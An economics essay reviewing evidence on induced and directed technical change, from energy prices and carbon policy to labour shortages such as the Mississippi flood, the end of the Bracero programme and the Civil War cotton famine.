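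The range of models on sale can become more efficient in three ways. If a falls, every model becomes cheaper to make ("overall technological change"). If b₁ moves closer to zero, extra efficiency becomes cheaper ("directional change"). Manufacturers can also offer more efficient models that they already knew how to make ("model substitution"). The formula implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between equipment and energy. Augmenting technology has no bias at that value, so any bias must appear as a change in b₁.

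They let a and b₁ vary with time, with efficiency standards, and with energy prices from three years earlier, since redesigning and retooling a product line takes about that long. Energy prices had no clear effect on a, so there was little sign that expensive energy sped up invention overall. Energy prices did affect the direction of invention in room air conditioners, where a 10 percent rise in the price of electricity reduced the extra cost of efficiency by about a tenth. The estimate for central air conditioners was proportionally similar but less certain, and there was no effect for water heaters.

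Model substitution requires no invention. A customer who minimizes the total of purchase cost and energy bills will cut energy use by 1/(1 − b₁) percent for each one percent rise in energy prices. With the 1975 values of b₁, a 10 percent price rise should cut energy use by about 7 percent for room air conditioners, 4.5 percent for central ones and 2 percent for water heaters.

The models that manufacturers offered did not always respond to energy prices as much as predicted. Room air conditioners did not respond until the US government required energy labels around 1980, and then responded about as much as predicted. The response for water heaters also grew after labels were required. Both sets of estimates are imprecise, so labels may have mattered less than this suggests. Central air conditioners responded about as much as predicted without labels, perhaps because customers take more care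 over a larger purchase.

The table shows how much prices and standards contributed to the average efficiency of the models on offer from 1973 to 1993, or to 1988 for central air conditioners. The parts do not add up exactly because the effects interact.

| Gain in energy efficiency | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
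| From energy prices | 8.2% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| From efficiency standards | 7.1% | not estimated | 7.6% |
| From neither | 12.7% | 36.8% | −1.1% |

Prices account for a quarter to a half of the gains, but that share includes model substitution. In the simulations behind the table, directional change contributes almost nothing for either kind of air conditioner, and prices had no measurable effect on direction for water heaters. Most of the price effect therefore seems to come from manufacturers offering models that were already feasible. If only new methods count as invention, much less of the improvement can be attributed to prices.

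The figures for standards have a similar problem. They describe the average efficiency of the models on offer, which rises when a manufacturer drops its least efficient models, even if it invents nothing. Newell and colleagues thought this was the main effect of the standards.

### Energy patents after the oil shocks

Patents record invention more directly. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had strong positive effects on energy patenting. The 1999 draft, which explains the method in detail, covers 22 technologies. Half supply energy, such as solar power, and half reduce the need for it, such as methods of reusing industrial waste heat.

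Popp dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the time of the research than the grant date. He measured each technology's patents as a share of all successful American applications, to account for changes in inventors' general willingness to patent.

Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp suspected that inventors were running out of good ideas and used citations to check. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so patents that later inventors cite often were probably useful to them.

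A raw count of citations would be misleading because it depends on how many later patents there are. Popp instead divided citations by the number of possible pairs of earlier and later patents. If 50 solar patents from one year could cite 100 from an earlier year, there are 5,000 possible pairs, and 100 actual citations give a rate of 2 percent. He then adjusted this rate for the age of the cited patents, changes in citation practice and the breadth of each field. The adjusted rate measured how useful each year's patents were to later inventors, and it fell over time in most of the technologies.

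With this measure included, the draft's estimates imply that a 10 percent rise in energy prices increases energy's share of patents by about 1 percent in the same year and another 4.5 percent in the next. If the price doubled and stayed there, the share would rise by about half. In an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge altered patenting by 6.8 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for changes in price.

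The timing is less certain than it appears from these figures. When Popp analysed the two groups of technologies separately, the response to current prices was much larger in each group than in the pooled estimate. For technologies that supply energy, the previous year's price had a negative effect. Popp suggested that many of these inventions already existed "off the shelf" and that companies patented them once high prices made them worth selling. If so, some of the early surge in patents came from companies commercialising old ideas.

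The results also depend heavily on how the analysis treats existing knowledge. When Popp replaced the citation measure with a simple time trend, the estimated effect of prices on energy-saving technologies became negative. The citation measure is better justified, since ideas do not run out at a steady rate. But it makes the price effect harder to interpret, because high prices may prompt research that uses up ideas. Popp's *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* found diminishing returns to energy research both within a single year and over time. If a price rise leaves fewer good ideas for later inventors, an estimate that holds the quality of knowledge constant will overstate the lasting response.

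Popp therefore expected a carbon tax to produce a quick but short-lived burst of patents. The pattern may differ for other inputs. In *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026) found that the response strengthened over time and was largest for battery minerals and rare earths.

### Clean and dirty cars

The studies by Popp and by Newell and colleagues both used American energy prices. With prices from only one country, it is hard to rule out that other events in the same years caused the changes in invention. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) compares firms that faced different fuel prices, using car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. It classes patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen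 vehicles as clean. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

In the appliance case, an inventor responds to expensive electricity by designing an air conditioner that uses less of it. An inventor who responds to expensive petrol by working on electric cars is instead replacing petrol with another source of energy. In Acemoglu's model, inventors work on replacing the scarce input when σ is above 1. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, estimated σ between clean and dirty energy from data on economic sectors in 26 countries and found that it was significantly above 1. Their estimate is consistent with inventors replacing petrol, though it is not specific to cars.

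The categories do not correspond exactly to saving and using fuel. A hybrid still burns petrol, and an improved combustion engine may burn less of it. *Fueling the innovative process*, a study of oil prices and car technology, describes earlier research which found that petrol price shocks had increased patenting on combustion engines. Expensive petrol can therefore prompt engineers to improve the old technology as well as replace it, and a fall in dirty patents could partly reflect less work on saving petrol.

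### Why a dirty past matters

Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, where past inventions influence what a firm invents next. A carmaker with many combustion-engine patents tends to produce more of them because its engineers know the field, its laboratories have the right equipment and each project can build on the last. Firms also learn from one another, so past dirty invention at other firms encourages more of it. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) reviews this literature and presents evidence of path dependence in firms' choice between green and dirty research.

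Some of the apparent effect of a firm's patenting history could come from permanent differences between firms. A company that has always been good at engines would have many engine patents, both old and new, even if the old ones did not help it produce the new ones. Data that follow the same firms over time help separate this explanation from a real effect of past patents, because researchers can check whether a firm's new patenting changes after its stock of old patents does.

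Path dependence corresponds to δ, or state dependence, in Acemoglu's model. Let N_C and N_D be the levels of clean and dirty technology. If the two energy sources are equally abundant and the two kinds of research are otherwise equally productive, the return to clean research relative to dirty research is

(N_C/N_D)^(δ − 1/σ).

A technological lead makes research easier but lowers the profit on each further invention, and the exponent combines these two effects. The table shows the relative return to clean research when σ is 2.

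| Lead of dirty technology | δ = 0.25 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 16 times | 2 | 0.25 |

When δ is 0.25, clean research is more profitable because clean technology is behind, so the gap tends to close by itself. But being behind makes clean research less attractive when δ is 1, so dirty technology keeps pulling ahead.

In the second case, a temporary policy can have a permanent effect. If dirty technology were 4 times as advanced as clean technology, the government would have to more than double the relative profit from clean inventions to move research towards them. Clean technology would need less support as it caught up, and none once it was ahead. But if the government waited until dirty technology was 16 times as advanced, it would have to more than quadruple that relative profit. Aghion and colleagues simulated the carbon taxes that would let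 clean car technology overtake dirty technology.

Their evidence that history matters implies that δ is above zero, but in this example research becomes locked into one technology only if δ is above 0.5. Judging whether a temporary policy would be enough therefore requires estimates of both σ and δ.

### Cheap gas and the decline of green patents

If expensive fossil fuel encourages clean invention, cheap fossil fuel should discourage it. The American shale boom, in which new drilling methods greatly increased the supply of natural gas, tests this. Acemoglu, Hemous and colleagues (2019) reported in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* that green electricity innovation collapsed during the boom.

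A later version, by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), uses a model in which producers can make electricity from coal, gas or clean sources and inventors choose which of these to improve. Cheap gas replaces coal, which emits more carbon for the same amount of electricity, so emissions fall at first. But it also reduces the reward for clean inventions, which delays the move to clean energy and can prevent it altogether. When the model is calibrated to the American electricity sector, this change in invention significantly raises emissions in the long run. The model also implies that subsidies in America's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 could help the country avoid a fossil-fuel trap.

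Unlike the observed fall in green patents, the long-run rise in emissions is a result of the model, and it depends on how strongly inventors respond to gas prices and how far each technology builds on its own past. The fall in patents may also have had causes other than gas. Solar panels became much cheaper during those years, which may have discouraged some inventors from pursuing rival designs. Popp's work suggests that an earlier rush of green research may also have left fewer good ideas to find.

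Energy patenting also declined more widely. Sterlacchini (2018) studied 19 rich countries from 1990 to 2013 and discussed the recent decline in their energy patents in light of the steep fall in oil prices. This fits the view that invention responds to falls in fossil fuel prices as well as rises.

### Do inventors change fields?

In many models of directed technical change, scientists move freely between fields, so a small change in relative profits can quickly shift research from dirty to clean technology. Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, tested this by following individual inventors of electricity technology as natural gas prices changed. They estimated separately how much existing clean inventors increased their patenting and how many new inventors entered the field.

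Most of the response came from people who were already clean inventors. New inventors accounted for a smaller share of it than they usually do of clean patents. An earlier draft from July 2023 found that very few people had patents in both clean and dirty energy. As Dugoua and Gerarden point out in their slides, researchers spend years acquiring specialised skills, so an expert on gas turbines cannot simply start designing solar cells.

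The two 2023 drafts also estimate that a rise in gas prices equal to the social cost of carbon would increase clean patenting by about one third in the medium run. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

Aghion and colleagues' finding that carmakers reduce dirty patenting as they increase clean patenting may still be consistent with this, because a carmaker can move money from its engine laboratory to its battery laboratory without any engineer changing fields. Electricity companies and carmakers may also differ.

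But the supply of specialists can limit the response. If existing clean inventors produce most of the new patents, a higher fuel price may eventually raise their pay more than their output. Dugoua and Gerarden concluded that governments may need to increase the number of clean inventors, for instance through training, as well as raise the price of carbon. This limit on supply is a milder form of the problem that arises in Acemoglu's model when only the scarce workers can invent machines for themselves.

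### The European carbon market

Regulations can raise the cost of using energy even if its market price stays the same. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell permits, so emissions have a price.

Calel and Dechezleprêtre's *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) compares companies that are similar in most respects, except that the system covers some of them and not others. Such companies exist because coverage depends on the installation. One company's plant can be included while a similar company's plant is left out, for example because it falls just below the size threshold. This is a stronger design than comparing Europe before and after 2005, because many other things changed over that time.

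The system increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their other patenting. It had no detectable effect on companies outside the system, so low-carbon patenting across Europe was only about 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. These figures imply that regulated companies accounted for roughly a tenth of Europe's low-carbon patents.

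The small total matters because a company that emits a lot of carbon does not necessarily invent the technology it uses. Power companies buy turbines and solar panels from specialist manufacturers, whose factories may fall outside the system. In Acemoglu's model, those manufacturers should respond most, because higher demand from regulated companies would make their inventions more profitable. The lack of any visible effect on them is some evidence against a large indirect response.

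This evidence is not conclusive, though, because the carbon price also affected electricity prices, which regulated and unregulated companies both pay. If it encouraged every company to invent, comparing the two groups would miss that effect.

### The Porter hypothesis

In the 1990s the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental regulation could benefit the companies it covered. Economists now distinguish the weak Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts invention, from the strong version, that these inventions save companies more than the regulation costs them.

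The bakery's two fuel-saving methods illustrate the difference. Suppose fuel still costs £1 a unit, but the government limits the baker to 7 units per 1,000 loaves. If the baker invents the method that needs 14 hours of labour, the weak hypothesis is true, but costs rise from £20 to £21. If the baker instead invents the method that needs 12 hours, costs fall to £19, and the strong hypothesis is true as long as the savings exceed the cost of the research.

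The second case leaves open why the baker needed a rule to find a method that saves money anyway. Managers may be too busy to notice profitable ideas, or may avoid research that rivals could copy. A company that starts early could also sell its technology to other countries if they later adopt the same rules. Each of these explanations is plausible for some companies, but none suggests that regulation usually pays for itself.

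The evidence for the weak version is fairly good. The European carbon market led to more low-carbon patents. Sterlacchini found that the overall strictness of a country's environmental policy had a more significant effect on energy patenting than individual measures did. *Fueling the innovative process* recounts how American emission standards led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter in 1975. Energy prices alone probably could not have produced the same result, because a converter cleans exhaust but saves the driver no fuel.

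Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, who introduced the distinction between the two versions in 1997, found more mixed results. American industries that spent more on complying with environmental rules later spent more on research but did not clearly obtain more patents. Some of that research may have gone into adapting existing equipment to the rules.

Evidence for the strong version must include profits or productivity, which patent counts do not measure. Stefan Ambec and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2013 and judged the results mixed. The appliance data suggest one reason for caution, since Newell and colleagues' estimates imply that cutting a water heater's gas use by 10 percent still added about 20 percent to its cost by 1990. Lower gas bills may have repaid the customer without necessarily raising the manufacturer's profits.

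Regulated companies in Europe did not reduce their other patenting, which rules out one possible drawback of regulation, but they still had to pay for permits, new equipment and the additional research. The evidence from the carbon market therefore supports the weak hypothesis but does not settle the strong one.

### From patents to savings

Many patented inventions never reach the market, and companies may keep useful methods secret. Even an accurate count of inventions would not show how much energy they saved.

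Popp's *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001) estimated how new technology affects energy use by matching energy patents to the 13 industries that used them. The median patent eventually saved its users more than $14.5 million in present value. Popp combined these savings with the response of patenting to energy prices and concluded that, when prices change, two-thirds of the resulting change in energy use comes from substitution and one-third from induced innovation.

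That division depends on the time period. In the 1998 draft of his study, Popp valued the median patent at nearly $9 million but still concluded that innovation would save much more energy than substitution in the long run, because knowledge accumulates while substitution happens only once. The difference between the two dollar figures shows how sensitive such estimates are to the method. The finding that substitution matters is more credible, since the appliance study also suggests that much of the response to prices came from known designs.

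More energy patents could also mean fewer inventions of other kinds. The European study found no such effect within regulated companies, but most patent studies do not test for it. Popp's use of patent shares makes the effect harder to detect. Total successful American patent applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, so a technology with the same number of patents in both years would have increased its share by 74 percent. That higher share would correctly indicate more energy research if inventors had simply become less willing to patent, but not if they had produced fewer inventions in other fields.

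Energy prices also usually change alongside other influences on invention. The US government increased its spending on energy research when energy was expensive and cut it sharply after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Popp tried to separate the effect of this spending from that of prices by using past research budgets and the president's party to predict federal spending. Newell and colleagues had to represent efficiency standards by the years in which manufacturers were preparing for them, so other events of the late 1980s could affect their result. Countries with high fuel taxes may also have stricter emission rules and larger subsidies for electric cars. Where these policies change together, researchers may credit fuel prices with some inventions that the other policies prompted.

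## Does scarce labour speed invention up or slow it down?

Studies of labour, like those of energy, have to distinguish a change in the amount of invention from a change in its direction. Habakkuk claimed that expensive labour made American industry progress faster than British industry, but most models of directed technical change do not settle how scarcity affects the pace of progress. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu finds that scarcity can either increase or reduce the amount of technical progress. Expensive labour raises the value of machines that replace workers. But scarcity also leaves fewer workers to use new technology, and high wages reduce the profits of the firms that would buy it.

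Even in a simple CES economy, scarce labour can shift research towards labour-augmenting technology while reducing the total amount of research. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.5 and labour earns two-thirds of all income. A 1 percent improvement in labour-augmenting technology is worth 1 percent of labour's income, and a 1 percent improvement in capital-augmenting technology is worth 1 percent of capital's income. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent, wages rise by about 0.67 percent, so labour's total income falls by about 0.33 percent. Capital's income falls by about 1.33 percent because each machine has fewer workers to run it. Inventors would shift towards labour-augmenting research, as Hicks would expect, because its return has fallen less, but they would do less research overall because both kinds pay less than before.

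### The theorem

Let G(L, θ) be the value of what firms produce with L workers and technology θ, and let C(θ) be the cost of developing that technology. In Acemoglu's main version, a monopolist develops the technology and sells it to many competing firms. In suitable units its profit is G − C, so it keeps improving θ until the next improvement would cost more than it brings in. If the workforce then changes slightly, the best level of technology changes by

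dθ/dL = G_Lθ / (C_θθ − G_θθ),

where the subscripts again denote second derivatives. The denominator is positive, so everything depends on the sign of G_Lθ, the effect of better technology on the marginal product of labour.

A smaller workforce leads to more advanced technology if better technology lowers labour's marginal product, and to less advanced technology if it raises labour's marginal product. Acemoglu calls the first kind of technology strongly labour-saving and the second strongly labour-complementary. The result follows from the same symmetry as the theorem on absolute bias. If a machine makes workers less useful, workers also make the machine less useful, so the machine is worth more when there are fewer workers.

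Weak bias holds in both cases. A shortage of workers biases technology against labour, either because inventors develop more technology that replaces workers or because they develop less that helps workers. Evidence of bias against a scarce input is therefore not enough to tell whether technology as a whole has advanced faster.

### Why standard growth models predict a slowdown

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ is 1, better technology multiplies output and so raises the marginal product of every input, including labour. Most growth models share this feature. Suppose output is proportional to L^(2/3) and the workforce halves. Output falls to 63 percent of its old level, so an invention that adds 10 percent to output is worth 37 percent less. In growth models that followed Romer (1990), a larger workforce means a larger market for inventors, so Acemoglu concludes that they imply the opposite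 of Habakkuk's claim.

CES production functions leave more room for strongly labour-saving technology. When technology augments labour and returns to scale are constant, Acemoglu's condition for such technology is that labour's share of income must be below 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With a labour share of two-thirds, σ must be below one-third. Gechert and colleagues' corrected estimate of 0.3 just meets this condition, but their uncorrected average of 0.9 is far too high. Whether scarce labour speeds invention up or slows it down can therefore depend on the value of σ, which economists have not agreed on.

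With the same labour share and a σ of 0.5, labour-augmenting technology is labour-saving in Hicks's sense, but it still raises the marginal product of labour. A shortage of workers therefore discourages this kind of technology.

Technology that augments capital is even less likely to be strongly labour-saving. With constant returns to labour and capital, it always raises labour's marginal product. It can be strongly labour-saving only if some third input, such as land, is in fixed supply and σ is high. For example, if a 1 percent increase in both labour and capital raises output by 0.7 percent, σ has to exceed 3.3.

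### Machines that take over tasks

Acemoglu gets closer to Habakkuk's result with models in which progress consists of machines taking over work that people used to do. He builds on a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production requires many tasks and either workers or machines can do each of them. Some tasks are easier to mechanise than others. Firms use machines wherever they are cheaper, so when wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms shift more tasks to machines.

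In this model, a new machine takes over a task instead of making workers better at it. The displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less. But automation also increases total output, which raises the value of those tasks. In Acemoglu's general version, labour's marginal product is certain to fall only when labour's income share or the marginal cost of better technology is small enough. In a variant with an additional fixed input, it always falls. Task-replacing technology therefore tends to be, but is not always, strongly labour-saving.

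Farming offers an example of each kind of technology. A tomato harvester gathers the same crop with fewer pickers, so growers want it more when pickers are scarce. A new fertilizer lets the same workers produce a larger crop from the same field. If it also makes an extra worker more valuable, because there is more to pick, growers want it less when pickers are scarce.

Wages have risen enormously over two centuries of technical progress, which is an obvious objection to treating technology as strongly labour-saving. Acemoglu accepts that this makes strongly labour-complementary technology look more plausible in general. But he also builds a growth model in which technology can be strongly labour-saving while wages rise. In the model, each round of automation lowers labour's marginal product at the time but adds to a stock of knowledge that makes everything more productive later. Scarce labour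 then leads to more automation and to faster growth in both wages and output.

The answer can also differ between industries. If the workforce shrinks and wages rise throughout the economy, technology will advance faster in industries where it is strongly labour-saving and more slowly in those where it is strongly labour-complementary. Faster invention in one industry is therefore poor evidence that scarce labour speeds up invention across the whole economy.

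### More machinery is not always progress

Acemoglu shows that when firms in a competitive market choose their own technology, with no spillovers between them, a small change in technology induced by scarcity can't raise net output, meaning output minus the cost of the technology. These firms have already chosen the technology that maximizes net output, so by the envelope theorem a small change in technology hardly affects it.

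One of Acemoglu's examples can be used to put numbers on it. Suppose that

G = 3[θK^(1/3) + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)]T^(2/3) and C = 3θ²/2,

where K is capital, T is land and both equal 1. A higher θ shifts work from people to machines. With a workforce of 1/64, the best θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. Now let the workforce fall by 49 percent, to 1/125. With the old technology the wage would rise to 6.25. The best θ is now 0.8, and once firms are using that technology the wage falls back to 5.

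The table gives net output as a percentage of its original level. In the first column, each farm has fixed land and capital of its own and chooses its own θ. In the second, a monopolist develops the technology and sells it as machines, which have a weight of one half in production.

| | Farms choose for themselves | Monopolist sells the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Old workforce, old technology | 100 | 100 |
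| Old workforce, new technology | 99.8 | 103.4 |
| Smaller workforce, old technology | 97.6 | 98.3 |
| Smaller workforce, new technology | 97.9 | 102.0 |

For the farms in the first column, the new technology recovers a little of what they lose with the workers. They had not adopted it before the shortage because it would have made them slightly worse off then. With a change in θ one-tenth as large, that loss would have been only one-hundredth as large. The monopolist receives only part of the benefit of its technology, so it stops improving θ too early for the economy as a whole. When a shortage prompts it to go further, the improvement adds to net output, and in this example the gain is larger than the loss from having half as many workers. Acemoglu writes that net output would fall if machines had a weight close to 1, but with these numbers it would still rise by about 1.2 percent.

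Spillovers can have the same effect as monopoly. If firms learn from one another's technology, each invests too little because it ignores what the others would gain.

The envelope result weakens the reading of Habakkuk in which American technology was more advanced because American firms used more machines. Scarce labour may have led them to install machines that British firms did not, but if firms in both countries were free to choose, the same machines would have lowered net output in Britain. To show that scarcity advanced technology, an economist needs evidence of invention or spillovers as well as of machines in use.

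### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Evidence on labour shortages is hard to interpret when the shortage develops slowly, because better machines may have driven the workers away. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied a sudden shortage that followed the Mississippi flood of 1927. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Refugee camps held 45 percent of the black population of the flooded districts in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. White planters, who depended on cheap black labour to grow cotton, controlled many of the camps and forced people to work. Many black families left for good.

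Hornbeck and Naidu used census data from 1900 to 1970 for 163 counties to compare flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. By 1930, the black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it never recovered. White newcomers kept the total population roughly constant, so planters lost especially cheap labour rather than labour in general.

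The value of farm machinery in flooded counties had returned to normal by 1930. By 1940 it was well above that of the comparison counties, and the gap kept growing. Flooded counties had an estimated 0.04 more tractors per farm in 1940 and 0.17 more in 1954. The later figures are less certain, since other things could have affected the two groups differently over several decades.

The gap in machinery between flooded counties and others opened slowly, and at first planters in flooded counties bought mules and horses again. This suggests that they were not just replacing ruined equipment with newer models, which would have produced an immediate jump in machinery, after which other counties caught up as their own equipment wore out. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked counties near other big southern rivers that had not flooded in 1927, and found no similar change.

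This is good evidence that a shortage of cheap labour leads farmers to adopt machines, but not that it leads anyone to invent them. Tractors were already on sale, and Hornbeck and Naidu thought the flood was probably too small to have encouraged invention. The value of farmland also did not jump after the flood, which suggests that landowners did not expect to gain from mechanising. The envelope theorem predicts this for farmers who could have bought tractors earlier but had preferred not to.

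### The end of the Bracero programme

A larger shortage came in the 1960s, and this time the US government created it on purpose. Since 1942, the Bracero agreements had let Mexican workers take seasonal jobs on American farms. The government ended the programme on the last day of 1964, hoping that losing almost half a million foreign workers would raise pay and employment for Americans.

In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) calculated how much wages should have risen in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of seasonal farm labour. Wages would rise by about 12 percent if farmers could change nothing else, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more of the equipment they already used. If they could switch to a more mechanised method, wages might not rise at all.

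To see why the last prediction holds, suppose growers already use both an old method that needs many workers per acre and a mechanised one that needs few. When workers leave, growers can switch land from the old method to the mechanised one until the remaining workers can farm all of it. Each method still uses the same number of workers per acre as before, so the marginal product of labour, and with it the wage, stays the same.

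Clemens and colleagues then compared states by how heavily they had relied on braceros in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had been more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers. They could reject the wage rise that their model predicts without technical change, but not the possibility that the policy had no effect on wages or employment. They attribute this partly to growers adopting methods that needed less labour and partly to growers switching crops.

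Acemoglu counts adopting existing methods as a technological advance when it raises net output. In the subject's original terms, however, moving land from one known method to another is substitution. Stable wages are also indirect evidence about technology. A change of crops alone could keep wages down, and a 3 percent rise would be much harder to distinguish from no change than a 12 percent rise.

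### Patents after the braceros left

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used the same event to look for new inventions. He studied 16 crops that had relied on foreign workers to different degrees, from lettuce, where they did 55 percent of the seasonal work in 1964, to tobacco, where they did only 2 percent. Most braceros worked on the harvest, so he collected American patents for harvesting and mowing technology from 1948 to 1985 and assigned each to the first crop named in its text. This gave him 2,563 patents.

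Patenting rose after 1964 for the crops that had lost the most workers. For each additional percentage point in its share of foreign labour, a crop gained about 3.3 percent more patents relative to the others. A one-standard-deviation increase, about 16 points, meant 71 percent more patents, or nearly three more a year for a crop with the average of four. The effect fell to 2.3 percent per point when San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

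Before 1965, patenting had followed similar paths in crops with more and less foreign labour, which suggests that the crops that relied on braceros were not already due for mechanisation. San also predicted each crop's reliance on foreign workers from its growers' distance from Mexico and from where people of Mexican origin had lived in 1940. Neither should have affected harvesting technology except through the supply of workers. The resulting estimates ranged from 3.0 to 4.9 percent per point, giving no sign that the original result was too high.

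The effect was strongest for the most labour-intensive work, as the table shows.

| Type of technology | Average share of a crop's labour | Change in patents per point of foreign labour |
|---|---|---|
| Working the soil | 14% | −0.5% |
| Cultivating | 26% | +0.9% |
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% |

The figure for working the soil is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the one for cultivating narrowly misses significance. San interprets the pattern as support for the theory, assuming that inventions for labour-intensive tasks are more likely to replace workers. He could not check this directly because patents often don't mention labour. For example, a patent granted in 1973 for a mechanical grape harvester does not contain the word.

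Patents began to rise almost as soon as the programme ended and peaked three or four years later. Research seldom produces results that quickly, so some of these inventions must have been nearly ready, like the "off the shelf" ideas that Popp suspected were behind the early surge in energy patents. San thinks most were new, because the gap between crops lasted for at least 15 years. If inventors had only patented old ideas in response to growers, the gap should have closed as those ideas ran out.

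The patent counts are small, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. More than a quarter of the observations, each covering one crop in one year, have no patents. Taken literally, the estimate also implies that patents for lettuce rose more than fivefold relative to those for tobacco, which is a large effect to infer from 16 crops.

### More invention, or invention moved?

San's method compares crops, so it would find the same difference if inventors had switched from tobacco to lettuce. His raw counts make a simple switch unlikely, because patents for the crops that used the fewest foreign workers hardly changed after 1965, while patents for the rest jumped. Harvesting patents for these 16 crops therefore probably increased in total. But the additional inventors may have come from other kinds of farm machinery or from other industries, which a comparison among crops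 can't detect. The study is good evidence that scarce labour prompted invention, but weaker evidence that the economy as a whole invented more.

Other studies concern the adoption of technology. According to San's summary of earlier work, Ethan Lewis, who co-wrote the Bracero wage study, found that American areas with relatively few low-skilled workers used more advanced technology. Acemoglu takes Lewis's research as evidence that the mix of skills in a city affects which technology its manufacturers choose. Acemoglu also cites his own work with Finkelstein on American hospitals. A reform of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, raised labour costs for hospitals with many Medicare patients, which appears to have led them to adopt more new technology. In both cases, suppliers might have developed the technology anyway.

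Immigrants also buy goods and sometimes become inventors, so a fall in ordinary immigration can reduce invention for reasons unrelated to the supply of labour. The Bracero programme is a cleaner case because its workers were temporary and had few other links to the American economy. But they worked in farming, and San notes that technical progress may replace workers more often in farming than elsewhere.

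Even in farming, San concludes, the new machines did not fully compensate farm owners for the loss of workers. Land values fell in counties that had depended on braceros, relative to other counties in the same group of states, and stayed lower until at least 1982. In states without braceros, they did not fall in this way. Consumers and other industries may have gained in ways that don't show up in land values. The policy therefore hurt the owners, and since American farm workers' pay did not rise, it did not clearly help the workers it was supposed to protect.

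If scarce labour encourages automation, plentiful labour should discourage it, and San applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. When AI systems replace workers, they make labour more abundant or cheaper, which reduces the reward for replacing the next group. Automation would then slow itself down and limit the unemployment it causes. The argument holds only if new AI technology lowers the marginal product of labour. If the technology mostly made workers more productive, a larger supply of labour would encourage more of it.

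## How strong is the response? Cotton, rare earths and college graduates

The studies of energy and farm labour measured how inventors responded when an input became scarce or expensive, but not how the inventions then affected that input's price. The most surprising prediction of Acemoglu's model is about this price effect. Under strong equilibrium bias, which requires σ to be above 2 − δ, an input that becomes more abundant ends up more expensive relative to other inputs.

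### What a test of strong bias requires

To test this, an economist needs a change in relative supply that comes from outside the market. Otherwise, supply may be responding to pay. If demand for graduates rises for any reason, their pay rises and more people go to college, so the data show higher supply and higher pay even if supply had no effect on technology.

The economist must also count inventions by the input they serve, because a price can recover without any invention, and must follow the relative price for years, because new technology takes time to come into use. Popp and most others who studied energy used prices to explain inventions, so they could not also treat prices as a result of inventions.

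An estimate of σ that does not depend on the inventions also helps a great deal. So does the price of a similar input that also became abundant but that inventors ignored, because that price indicates what would have happened without new technology.

### Machines for Indian cotton

*Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) studies a case that comes close to meeting these requirements. In 1860 British mills bought 77 percent of their imported cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. By 1862, India supplied 74 percent of Britain's cotton imports. The war, which had nothing to do with British machinery, had raised the supply of Indian cotton relative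 to American cotton at least twelvefold.

Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that Americans used to remove seeds tended to cut the fibre. Shippers compressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase its weight. Three kinds of machine could help: gins; openers and scutchers, which loosened and cleaned the cotton; and carding machines with parts for removing dirt.

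Hanlon divided British patents for preparing and spinning cotton from 1855 to 1876 into 22 groups and compared these three with the other 19. The three groups made up about 4 to 6 percent of the patents before the war and more than 15 percent during it, with a peak in 1863. By 1867 they were back to 6 percent. On average, wartime patenting in the three groups was about three times what the trend in the other groups would imply. Owners thought fewer than one in five patents worth renewing after three years. These renewed patents rose at least as much in the three groups, although that estimate is less certain.

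The response was fast. Carding patents rose first, followed by patents for openers and scutchers in 1862–63 and gins in 1863–64. Many carding patents covered changes to parts of existing machines. Gins took longer because they were often entirely new machines, and British firms had little experience making them. Dobson & Barlow, a large machinery maker in Bolton, had no record of gin orders before the war and then went through four designs in about four years.

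Patents for other spinning machinery and for weaving did not rise, so the shortage seems to have increased invention in one small branch of the industry. As with San's harvesting patents, some of the inventors may have come from elsewhere in the economy.

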